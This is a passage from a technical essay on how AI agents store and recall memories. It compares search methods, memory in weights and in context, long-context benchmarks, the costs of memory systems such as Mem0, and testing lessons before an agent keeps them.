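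A good agent can compensate for a poor search method. Zhao and colleagues extended part of BRIGHT by having experts divide each question into the points an answer needs, nearly four on average. In a single search, keyword search scored 40.3 on a measure of how well the results covered those points, while the best embedding model scored 68.0. When GPT-5-mini could search repeatedly and decide when to stop, its final answers scored almost the same with either method, 4.42 out of 5 with keywords and 4.43 with the embedding model. The agent's follow-up questions contained more specific words, which made keyword search more effective. It needed 5.7 rounds with keywords and 5.1 with the embedding model.

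Agents do much worse when they can't turn what they are looking for into good search terms. In another OBLIQ-Bench task, the query is a vague recollection of an exchange in a US congressional hearing, with no names or dates, and the store contains 213,650 passages. An agent using GPT-5.2 had the right passage among its first ten results for 18.5% of queries. The same model could usually recognise the passage, though. When the researchers added it to a pool of about 300 similar ones, the model ranked it in the top ten 95.7% of the time.

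### Scoring every memory for usefulness

If a model can recognise a useful memory but not search for it, an agent can show the model every stored memory. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Jev, a language model adapted to return a probability instead of text. Jev estimates how likely each memory is to contain information needed for a good response, including indirectly relevant information. Jetriever then passes the five memories with the highest probabilities to the model that writes the answer.

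On InMind, each request came with 241 stored exchanges between the user and the agent. Jetriever ranked the exchange with the needed fact first for 84.8% of requests, compared with 1.6% for keyword search and 0% for a small embedding model. With Jetriever, GPT-5-mini responded correctly 76.0% of the time, close to the 84.0% it achieved when the researchers gave it the fact.

Jetriever also did better on 60 questions sampled from a broader memory test, averaging 55.4% compared with 44.3% for an agent that repeatedly searches raw conversations. It scored higher on 13 questions and lower on 3. But it judges each memory separately, so it may miss facts that are useful only in combination. It got one right out of seven questions that required combining several facts, some of which had changed.

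Scoring the 241 exchanges cost an average of $0.00834 per request. In a separate test with 100 simultaneous requests, Jev scored 71.5 memories per second. Because Jetriever scores everything, both cost and time grow in proportion to N. At the same rates, larger stores would require:

| Memories | Cost per request | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | $0.008 | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 | $0.35 | 2.3 minutes |
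| 1 million | $35 | 3.9 hours |
| 1 billion | $35,000 | 162 days |

Running more requests at once would reduce the time but not the cost. In the simple model of benefit and cost from the first section, with s = 1.5, a task worth $1 would justify a store of only about 600 memories at this price, and a task worth $100 would justify about 13,000. This is a real limit for an agent that relies on full scoring, although a thousandfold fall in price would raise it a hundredfold.

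A similarity search could avoid linear growth by narrowing the store first, but it would discard the memories that Jetriever is designed to find. Scoring whole conversations instead of single exchanges cut the number of candidates from 241 to 47. The cost fell by only 31%, presumably because Jev still had to read much of the same text, and the right conversation ranked first for only 49.6% of requests. Li and colleagues hope for smaller models that still have enough world knowledge to identify the connections.

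Another approach is to keep important facts in the context at all times. In the original InMind study, a model maintained a file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the agent read all of it before every answer. The agent scored 68.8% without any search. But the file can't hold every fact, so the model has to predict which ones will matter.

### Whether greater capability makes selection harder

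A better reasoner knows of more possible connections, so more of its stored memories may seem relevant. When a user asks about putting lilies on the table, an agent that knows nothing about lilies has no reason to hesitate, but one that knows they are poisonous to cats has to find out whether the user has a cat. It might also consider birds, toddlers and housemates with allergies.

Each of these possibilities can require its own search. No stored memory resembles the question "what could make lilies dangerous for this user?", so the agent has to guess "cat" and search for that. One agent in the InMind study could search up to fifteen times per request and still got at most 7.2% of requests right. A good reasoner can also keep searching for too long. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent found the right passage in the second round and then spent four more rounds testing other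 ideas.

But more capable models also write better search queries. On BRIGHT, the same keyword search scored 19.4 with reasoning from a small model, GritLM-7B, 25.7 with Llama 3 70B and 27.0 with GPT-4. The agent from *A New Role for Relevance* was 79% accurate with the smallest version of GPT-5.4 and 91% accurate with the full version. The full version also used its search and reading tools less, about 25 times per question instead of 36. A later section compares models of different ability in more detail.

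Better questions don't help if the relevant property is hard to put into words. In one OBLIQ-Bench task, the system is given a passage and must find others by the same author on different subjects. Searching with the original passage scored 16.4, but searching with a query that GPT-5.2 wrote from it scored only 2.7. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that the rewriting kept the passage's topic but not its style.

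Seeing a connection and judging its importance also appear to be separate skills. The Jetriever study compared three models on 20 InMind tasks:

| Model | Needed memory in top 50 | Needed memory first |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model | 90% | 40% |

The third model, Laya, has far fewer parameters and less world knowledge, and it placed the needed memory in its top 50 in only 30% of tasks. Qwen3.5-9B apparently saw as many of the right connections as Jev but gave high scores to too many other memories. The researchers attribute this difference to Jev's training, which rewarded accurate probabilities. If so, an agent that sees more connections will find selection harder unless it also gets better at judging them, and training can improve that judgement. Twenty tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

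## Recall from a model's weights and from its context

Most of the agents described so far searched a store outside the language model. The model can also use knowledge in its weights and its context, without a separate search program.

### What recall from weights costs

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token requires a forward pass, in which lists of numbers go through a stack of layers and each layer multiplies them by its weights. A model with 7 billion weights that uses all of them performs about 14 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This count is the same whether training stored a thousand facts or a hundred million.

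The time needed to recall a fact from a model of fixed size therefore does not grow with N. The limits on recall are how much the weights can hold and any interference between the facts stored in them.

Researchers measure capacity in bits. Picking out one of a million equally likely answers takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is roughly a million. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much models retained from controlled collections of facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, or 700 million facts of 20 bits each. The researchers estimated that this is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

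Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can memorise 3.6 bits per parameter by training them on random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. When trained on larger and larger sets of text, models memorised until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples.

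A model may need a lot of training to store as many facts as its weights can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

A model needs less capacity if some of its answers can be wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the minimum for n independent yes-or-no facts with an error rate of δ as n(1 - h(δ)) bits, where h(δ) = -δ log₂ δ - (1 - δ) log₂(1 - δ). A billion such facts need a billion bits for perfect recall, but only 531 million if a tenth of the answers can be wrong. Facts that follow from a shared rule need even fewer bits.

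Storing more facts does increase the computation per token when a model has to grow to hold them. At 2 bits per parameter, a 20-bit fact takes up 10 parameters. In a model that uses every parameter for every token, that fact adds about 20 operations to each token the model writes, even when the token is unrelated to the fact. A billion facts add 20 billion operations per token, so the computation grows linearly with the number of facts, as it does in a full scan.

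Designers can avoid it by using only part of the model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few experts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model of the same name, describes a main network that uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each token it writes.

### The load ratio and interference

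If new facts go into weights that already hold others, they can change the old ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how full such a memory is with a load ratio:

ρ = I / (κM),

where I is the information the model has to keep, in bits, M is the number of memory parameters and κ is the number of bits each can hold. With κ = 2, a memory of 7 billion parameters that has to keep 7 billion bits has a load ratio of 0.5.

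The paper then proposes a scaling hypothesis for memory in weights. It splits a model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from whichever resource is scarcest: experience, capacity or the computation spent on writing facts into the weights. The other is interference, which stays near zero until ρ reaches a critical value, ρ*, and then rises. To illustrate the shape, the paper uses the formula

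interference = 0.6 × (ρ/ρ*)² / (1 + (ρ/ρ*)²).

This adds 0.006 to the error at a tenth of the critical load, 0.3 at the critical load, and 0.59 at ten times that load. These numbers are illustrative and were not fitted to data.

The evidence comes mostly from model editing, in which researchers change a trained model's weights to insert particular facts. With a method called ROME, models deteriorated after roughly 100 to 1,000 successive edits. Another method, MEMIT, caused severe forgetting in a 6-billion-parameter model after about 1,400 successive edits, but it could insert 10,000 facts into the same model in a single batch.

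The damage must come largely from how the edits were made, because the model had enough room for the new facts. At 20 bits each, 1,400 facts take up 28,000 bits, and 6 billion parameters can hold about 12 billion bits. Keeping new facts in a separate set of parameters helps. A system called WISE, which does this, still worked after 3,000 successive edits.

Using more computation to store each fact also improves recall. In an artificial task, GradMem stored pairs of items in a fixed memory of eight lists of numbers. With one update step, it recalled every pair when given 4, but only 32.6% when given 96. With five steps, it recalled 88.4% of the 96.

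The hypothesis allows for such results by letting ρ* depend on the type of memory and the method of writing to it. This makes it hard to refute, since a critical value that can move by orders of magnitude will fit most findings. The most direct test would be to measure the effect of load at several capacities and see whether the curves coincide when plotted against ρ. When the paper was written, studies had varied capacity or load but not both.

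Greater capability doesn't clearly protect a model from interference. The paper cites studies of repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in which larger models forgot more than smaller ones, at sizes from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger. An agent can also avoid the problem by storing new facts outside its weights.

### Searching a memory layer with product keys

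Another way to add capacity is a memory layer, a large table inside the network. Each of its N entries has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the k keys whose inner products with the query are highest, and outputs a weighted sum of their values. If the layer compared the query with every key, the computation per token would again grow linearly with N.

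Product keys, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid most of those comparisons. The search works as follows:

1. The layer keeps two lists of √N half-keys. Each full key joins one half-key from the first list to one from the second, so two lists of 8,000 make 64 million full keys.
2. It cuts the query in half and scores each half against one list, which takes 16,000 comparisons.
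3. It keeps the k best half-keys from each list and adds up the scores of all k² pairs. With k = 32, that is 1,024 sums.
4. It returns the k pairs with the highest totals.

This finds the true top k, which graph search does not guarantee. If a pair's first half is not among the k best in its list, at least k other first halves would score higher with the same second half, so the pair can't be in the top k. The drawback is that keys can't be placed freely, because thousands of entries share each half-key.

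The number of comparisons grows as √N, so a table with 64 times as many entries needs 8 times as many. *Memory Layers at Scale*, a 2024 study from Meta, tested tables of this kind in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports the scores on two tests of factual recall:

| Entries in the table | NaturalQuestions, accuracy | TriviaQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
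| No table | 7.76 | 32.64 |
| 1 million | 13.68 | 42.89 |
| 16 million | 20.14 | 58.67 |
| 64 million | 20.78 | 62.14 |

Both scores kept rising, though the last fourfold increase added little on NaturalQuestions. The model learned its table during its original training, so these results don't show what would happen if an agent kept adding new facts to such a table.

### Lookup memory in the models of 2026

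Engram, the lookup table that Cheng and colleagues built, works like a hash table, so different strings can get the same address. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token strings, far more than a table of a few million entries can hold. Most of those strings never occur in real text, but many of the rest still have to share addresses.

Cheng and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They look up each string in several tables that use different formulas, so two strings that collide in one table will seldom collide in the others. They also multiply the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the entry fits the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of these gates in two recent models, explains that a gate suppresses an entry that conflicts with the context. Gates tend to open for names and fixed phrases.

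The gate needs some context, so the table's position matters. Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best at the second layer. By then the model has combined information from nearby words once, but it hasn't yet used many layers to identify a name. An ordinary model needs about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales".

A fixed address also makes storage cheaper. As soon as the program has the tokens, it can calculate which entries it will need and fetch them while the earlier layers are running. A table of 100 billion parameters could therefore be stored in a computer's main memory, instead of the expensive memory on its AI chips, and slow the model by less than 3%.

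DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, where it adds 196 billion parameters to the main network's 552 billion. For each token, the model looks up the last two, three and four tokens in eight tables each, at two layers, so it retrieves 48 entries out of about 770 million. *NGM* (2026) lists similar lookup designs in other models, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and builds a version that needs no extra training.

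More memory has helped with some tasks but not others. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table in their main model from 5.7 billion to 18.5 billion parameters, its score on PopQA, a test of facts, rose from 19.4% to 21.2%, and its score on BBH, a test of reasoning, also improved. But its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 40.8% to 38.4%. The researchers suspect that the larger table needed more training.

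Such a table could link the word "macaron" to almond flour, but the rest of the network would have to connect almond flour to a friend's allergy.

Broad knowledge doesn't seem to reduce general ability, at least in the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on both its overall index and accuracy in a test of factual knowledge.

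### How attention reads the context

A model's context holds far less information than its weights. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain at most 17 million bits, whereas 552 billion parameters at 2 bits each could hold about a trillion. But the context can hold information that wasn't in the training data, such as what a user said this morning.

Models read the context by a process called attention. In each layer, it works like this:

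1. Every token in the context has a key and a value, which the layer computes once and keeps.
2. The newest token gets a query.
3. The layer takes the inner product of the query with each key, which gives every token a score.
4. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are weights that add up to 1.
5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds them all together.

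If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 1 and 1, and the weights are 79%, 11% and 11%. The output is mostly the first token's value, with a little of the other two.

Attention scans the full context for each new token, computing n scores when the context holds n tokens. Processing a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 scores in each layer, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million.

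The keys and values also take up memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the main part of this to 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, which would come to about 390 gigabytes for a million tokens.

DeepSeek's model also avoids most of the reading. In certain layers, a small component called an indexer quickly scores each stored entry, and attention uses only the 512 with the highest scores. The first indexer in the second half of the network also selects a pool of promising positions (16,384 in the report's example), and later indexers search only that pool. As a result, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

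The first indexer still scans everything, so arithmetic per token grows linearly with context length, but with a very small constant. If the extra quarter keeps growing in proportion to length, a context of a billion tokens would need about 250 times as much arithmetic per token as a short one, and so would need a better index.

Long contexts are also expensive. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens, doubled for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. The largest permitted input, 922,000 tokens, therefore costs $14.75 per request, although text that OpenAI has recently stored for reuse costs a twentieth as much.

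### Why attention gets diluted

Attention can go wrong even when cost is no object, because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose one token is relevant and scores m higher than the other n - 1, which all score the same. Its weight is

e^m / (e^m + n - 1).

With a lead of 10, e^m is about 22,000. That easily outweighs 999 rivals but not 999,999 of them:

| Tokens in the context | Weight of the relevant token with a lead of 10 | Lead needed to keep a weight of 96% |
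|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 1 million | 2% | 16.9 |

The relevant token's lead in attention score has to grow as ln n, where n is the context length, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Otherwise, as the context grows, the other tokens' values outweigh the relevant one in the average.

A token can have the highest score and still be outweighed by the other tokens combined. If the scores of a million other tokens vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, a token can typically match the highest of them by scoring 5.3 above their average, but it must score about 14.3 above the average to outweigh all of them together.

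One correction is to multiply every score by a number proportional to ln n, as David Chiang and Peter Cholak proposed in 2022. The relevant token's lead then grows with the length of the context. If the multiplier gives a lead of 10 at 1,000 tokens, the lead becomes 20 at a million, and the relevant token gets 99.8% of the weight. This corrects dilution but makes confusion worse, because the multiplier enlarges every difference between scores, including a distractor's lead over the relevant token.

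Another correction is to discard most of the context before calculating the attention weights. Among 512 entries, one whose score leads the others by 10 gets 98% of the weight, however long the original text was. DeepSeek's indexers therefore reduce dilution as well as computation. The relevant entry must still rank among the top 512, but the score needed for that grows much more slowly with context length than the score needed to overcome dilution.

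A lookup table can also improve a model's recall from its context. When Cheng and colleagues added their table to a model, recall of several facts planted in a 32,000-token text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. They think the table took over recognizing common phrases, which freed attention for more distant text.

### Finding one passage in a long context

In the simplest test of long-context recall, known as "needle in a haystack", a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. Good models now find the sentence nearly every time. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, point out that a model can accept a long input without using it well, and that earlier models failed even this test.

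A harder test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains that the model gets a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and it has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. For example, it might have to repeat the third of eight poems about the same animal, with the other seven as close distractors.

The table gives scores for the version with eight such requests in contexts of up to about a million tokens. The scores come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, and from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The OpenAI models' scores cover contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

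| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The best score rose by 20 points between March and September, but long-context recall didn't improve with every new model. Opus 4.7 did far worse than the model it followed. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty.

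OpenAI's figures also show that longer contexts made the task harder, but much less so for the more capable model. In contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In contexts twice as long, Sol's score was 17.7 points lower and Astra's was 3.7 points lower.

A context may also contain outdated values. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun gave models a stream of updates to several items and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of earlier updates, even though the right answers came just before the question. The models often answered with an outdated value, and telling them to ignore the earlier values helped only a little. A 2026 model might do much better than these older ones.

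*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites tests in which models wrote that a fact had changed but then failed to apply the change in their final answers.

### Combining many facts from a long context

Some tasks depend on the whole context, so there is no single passage to find. RULER, a set of long-context tests, includes both kinds. Cheng and colleagues ran it on their models with texts of 32,000 tokens:

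| Task | Without lookup table | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Follow a chain of variables | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Answer questions | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Name the most common words in a list | 4.5% | 5.9% |

A model can thus find one fact perfectly but almost entirely fail to count words in text of the same length. These were small research models, and a stronger one would count better. Scores on a similar task, finding the most frequent words in a coded text, rose from 73.0% to 99.3% with the table, so results depend a lot on the details of the test.

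Stronger models show a smaller gap of the same kind. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points. In one version, the model must find the points that link directly to a given point. In another, it must find the points that can be reached from a given point in a set number of steps, so it must start each search from the results of the last. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports scores from Anthropic's documentation for its 2026 models. With a million tokens of context, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links but 79.4 on the multi-step version.

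On that second version, Mythos 5's score fell by 11.7 points, from 91.1, when the context increased from 256,000 to a million tokens. The older Claude Opus 4.8 lost 17.8 points, from 85.9. The more capable model again lost less, but it lost much more than GPT-6 Astra did on MRCR, though this comparison is rough because the tests and lengths differ. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page, lists that model at 81% for "long-context reasoning", well below its MRCR scores, but doesn't name the test.

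*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes two failures that such scores can mix. In a selection failure, the needed evidence never reaches the model's context, or arrives late or badly placed. In a utilisation failure, the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it properly. GPT-5-mini got 16% of the InMind tasks wrong even with the needed fact in its context, and better search would not have fixed those errors.

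Qiu expects better models to need less help selecting and arranging their context. They would still need a way to get current information, such as the latest version of a program or a sensor reading, because training cannot supply it. This prediction comes from a position paper that reports no experiments of its own.

Extra context also has diminishing returns. Qiu describes a study that modelled performance on three tasks as the product of two curves, one for training computation and one for context length. Both curves level off, and the length at which context stops helping depends on the task. A longer context takes more computation to process whether or not it helps, so for many tasks the best context will be shorter than the longest one the model accepts.

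## The cost of keeping a growing store usable

An agent can keep its context short by storing most of what it knows outside the model and searching for facts as it needs them. To make those searches fast and accurate, many memory systems do extra work whenever they save something. They extract facts from conversations, merge duplicates, correct mistakes and sometimes delete what is out of date.

### One memory from writing to deletion

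Suppose the cook has an AI assistant that uses the memory system Mem0. In March she mentions that her oven runs hot, so she bakes her lemon cake at 160°C instead of 180°C. Omri and colleagues describe how Mem0 writes to its store, which in this case would work as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation and extracts short facts, such as "her oven runs 20 degrees hot".
2. A second model turns each fact into an embedding.
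3. Mem0 searches the store for similar facts.
4. It then adds the new fact, updates an old one or deletes an old one.

Reading takes much less compute. When the cook asks about a sponge cake in April, Mem0 runs one similarity search, which doesn't need a language model.

In June the cook buys an accurate oven, so the fact about the old one is out of date. The assistant should also correct the note that she bakes her lemon cake at 160°C, because that temperature depends on the old oven, though the note may not mention the oven. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that linking each conclusion to its evidence helps an agent find the conclusions it needs to review.

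The assistant may also consolidate its notes. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that merging memories can lose details, the order of events or the conditions under which something was true. Several notes about cakes baked at 160°C might become the false note "she prefers low baking temperatures". The survey uses "forgetting" to mean hiding, archiving or down-ranking a memory, as well as deleting it.

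### What memory systems cost to run

In June 2026, Omri and colleagues published measurements of ten memory systems. One comparison used five conversation histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 300 questions about them. The table shows five of the systems, all using the language model Qwen3-32B. The time and energy figures include both building the store and answering the questions.

| System | How it writes | Correct answers | Time | Energy (kJ) |
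|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Indexes the words | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 582 |
| HippoRAG v2 | Extracts facts and links them | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 1,339 |
| Mem0 | Extracts facts and revises old ones | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,878 |
| A-Mem | Links notes and rewrites related ones | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 14,864 |
| Letta | Lets the language model decide what to write | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 15,429 |

In most systems that used a language model to build their store, writing to the store used most of the energy. Mem0 used about nine times as much energy to build its store from one history as BM25 used to index that history and answer all 60 questions about it.

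The extra work didn't improve the answers here. BM25 also scored highest across a wider set of tests, though the researchers caution that many of those tests favor exact word matches. On harder kinds of question, the systems that extract facts and links came closer to BM25 or beat it.

When the researchers then lengthened one user's history from about 64,000 tokens to about a million, search time stayed nearly constant. BM25 and plain embedding search used almost no language-model tokens for writing at any length. But in Letta, A-Mem and a third system, MIRIX, token use for writing grew faster than the history.

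In these three systems, a language model controls writes to the memory store. For each new piece of information, it searches the store and assesses what it finds before merging or rewriting anything. A larger store gives it more to assess, so each write takes more tokens.

Suppose each write takes 1,000 tokens plus one for every memory already in the store. Writing 1,000 memories then takes about 1.5 million tokens, and writing 16,000 takes about 144 million, which is 96 times as many tokens for a store 16 times larger.

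An agent can avoid this growth by comparing each new memory with only the ten most similar ones. It may then miss conflicts between memories that don't resemble each other, such as one about a new oven and one about the temperature for a lemon cake.

### When writing falls behind

Slow saving also delays access to new information. Omri and colleagues replayed 20 multi-part physics tasks in which later sessions depended on the results of earlier ones, with a new session starting every five seconds. BM25 took about a millisecond to save a session and Mem0 took about ten seconds. Some saves in the slower systems took more than 100 seconds.

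If every write takes ten seconds and a session arrives every five, only about 50 of the first 100 sessions are in the store when the hundredth arrives. The agent must either wait or work from an outdated store. Few people would start a new session every five seconds, but a busy automated agent might.

Much of this cost is avoidable. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) describes a system that uses a small local model to sort each turn of a conversation and sends only turns that describe events to a paid model. The paper reports that on one long test this cut the bill 146-fold compared with HippoRAG v2 and 248-fold compared with A-Mem. On another test, where most turns described events, the bill fell by only about half compared with HippoRAG v2. These figures exclude the cost of running the local model.

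*Use and Disuse* (2026) measured the total cost of doing tasks and maintaining memory over long sequences of tasks. With the paper's own consolidation method, later tasks went better without costing more on average. Consolidation calls made up only about 1% of the cost, although rewriting earlier text also prevents the agent from reusing stored computations. Writing memories cost far more with Mem0. In one set of tests, about 73% of its cost came from output tokens, most of which it produced while writing memories.

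### How many uses repay the cost of writing

Expensive writing can still be worthwhile if the agent uses the result often enough. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the average cost over n uses as

cost per use = (cost of building + cost of upkeep) / n + cost of each query.

Measurements by Omri and colleagues show how large n may have to be. Averaged over their wider set of tests, Mem0 took about 4,108 seconds to build its store and 2.2 seconds to answer a question. BM25 took less than a second to build its store and 7.4 seconds to answer a question. Mem0 therefore saved 5.2 seconds per question and would need about 790 questions to make up for its build time. Even this comparison favors Mem0 because it ignores accuracy. Mem0 answered 26.8% of questions correctly, while BM25 answered 55.8%.

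Frequent use can also justify putting knowledge into a different form. *Memory³* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three forms for a language model with 2.4 billion parameters. Plain text takes no compute to write, but the model has to process it again each time it uses the text. Knowledge in the weights takes a lot of compute to write but little to use. The third form, called explicit memory, stores attention keys and values that the model has already computed from a text.

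By one estimate, explicit memory requires the least total computation for knowledge that a model will use between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. Below that range, plain text requires less. Above it, storing the knowledge in the model's weights may require less, but the estimate used only a lower bound on the computation needed to train knowledge into the weights, so the true upper limit could be higher than 13,400.

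These calculations assume that the knowledge stays correct. If the cook had replaced her oven in April, the assistant would have had only a month to save as much work as it had spent writing down the old oven's fault.

### How the scarcest resource sets a plateau

Money and effort spent on writing compete with other uses of the same budget. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, published in October 2026, gives a formula for the hypothesis mentioned earlier, that an agent's avoidable error depends on whichever is scarcest of experience, storage, reading and upkeep. For an external store, it is

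excess error ≈ the largest value of a × x^(-α) among the four resources.

Excess error is the avoidable part of the agent's error. For each resource, x is the amount available relative to a reference amount, a is the error that remains at the reference amount, and α determines how quickly that error falls as x grows. In the first section's model, where demand follows a power law, α for storage capacity would be s - 1.

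Because only the largest term counts, adding more of any other resource does nothing. The following example uses made-up values, with α = 0.5 for both resources, a = 0.4 for capacity and a = 0.2 for reading:

| Capacity | Reading | Capacity term | Reading term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

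If an engineer increases only the capacity, the error levels off at 0.20. Reading four times as much text halves the remaining error, but an engineer who hadn't tried this might conclude that the agent had reached its limit.

The exponents also determine how much more an agent has to read to keep improving. For the reading term to keep pace with the experience term, reading per question has to grow as experience raised to a power, which is α for experience divided by α for reading. If the two exponents are equal, an agent with a thousand times as much experience has to read a thousand times as much text per question, which could easily limit improvement in practice. But the paper notes that reading can stay constant if each question needs only a fixed number of records and the index reliably finds them. Nobody has yet measured the exponents for external memory, so we can't tell from the formula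 which case is typical.

The paper's tests support the idea that storage and reading depend on each other. The test described in the first section used 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. Increasing the reading from 512 to 2,048 tokens per question added 3.82 points with the full history in the store, but only 0.89 with an eighth of it. The difference of 2.93 points (95% interval 2.06 to 4.02) is unlikely to be due to chance. On a sample from another test, the same increase in reading raised accuracy from 35% to 44% with the full history.

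These results agree with the formula only in direction, and many other formulas would also predict that extra reading helps more when there is more to read.

### Why more experience made one agent worse

The paper's test of Mem0 is harder to reconcile with the formula. In one set of runs, memory raised the agent's score on a fixed set of 50 questions by 7.10 points after 64 training dialogues, but lowered it by 10.43 points after 128 and by 13.93 after 256.

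The averages in the first section also include a second set of runs with a higher storage limit. The store never reached either limit, so the second set effectively repeated the first. It must have shown a loss of about 0.7 points after 64 dialogues and about 9 after 256, so the later harm is much better established than the early gain.

The formula describes the best possible management of a memory, where more experience can leave the error unchanged but cannot increase it. Mem0's management fell short of this ideal. Consolidating every 16 or 64 dialogues cut the final store by more than half, to about 1,800 tokens, but the agent still did worse with its memory than without it. This fits the earlier explanation that the harm came from the content of the notes.

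### Testing lessons before storing them

An agent can try to prevent such harm by checking a lesson before it enters the store. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, developed a method that treats each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent has to specify when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how a program can verify it. The agent then applies the lesson temporarily to three sets of test tasks:

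- Eight tasks on which the lesson should help. The average score has to rise by at least 3 percentage points.
- Sixteen tasks chosen to expose mistakes, such as cases that look similar but call for something else. The failure rate can be at most 5%, so a single failure is too many.
- Sixteen tasks that the agent could already do. The average loss can be at most 1 point.

One lesson was that when a user asks to reschedule something, the agent should edit the existing calendar event. It raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks where it should help, but failed 3 of the 16 tasks meant to expose mistakes. For example, editing the existing event was wrong when the user wanted a second one. The method allows one attempt to narrow a lesson, and the agent used it to limit this lesson to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points,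 but the lesson no longer failed any of the 16 tasks.

In one run, the agent kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the first set of tasks, but the agent rejected them because they did too much harm on other tasks. On average, these 101 lessons failed 23% of the tasks meant to expose mistakes. An agent that judged lessons only by whether they helped would have stored them too.

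Tang and colleagues varied the number of lessons an agent could keep from none to 320. When the agent stored every lesson, its success rate rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Searches took more resources, and the agent broke more of the tasks' requirements. Simple limits, such as keeping only the most recent lessons, stopped the store from growing too large but discarded useful lessons. Once the agent had 120 to 150 tested lessons, it succeeded on about 70% to 72% of tasks.

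Beyond that size, even tested lessons added very little. There may be a limit on how many lessons an agent can use, or there may have been little left to learn from the test tasks.

Testing also takes a lot of work. The best versions of the method typically ran 20 to 40 checks per proposed lesson, or roughly 70 to 150 per lesson kept if the agent keeps 104 of every 380. The number of checks doesn't grow with the store, but as an agent's abilities grow, a fixed set of 16 old tasks covers a smaller share of them.

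The method also needs tasks whose results a program can verify. When a language model judged the lessons instead, the share of stored lessons that caused harm rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. For many everyday lessons, such as how a user likes to receive bad news, someone's judgement is the best test available.

### What consolidation loses

Consolidation should let an agent know more with a smaller store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests that the capacity an agent needs grows as E^ν, where E is its experience. For unrelated facts, ν is about 1, so capacity must grow roughly in proportion to experience. If many experiences follow the same rules, ν is lower. With ν = 0.5, an agent with 100 times as much experience needs only 10 times the capacity.

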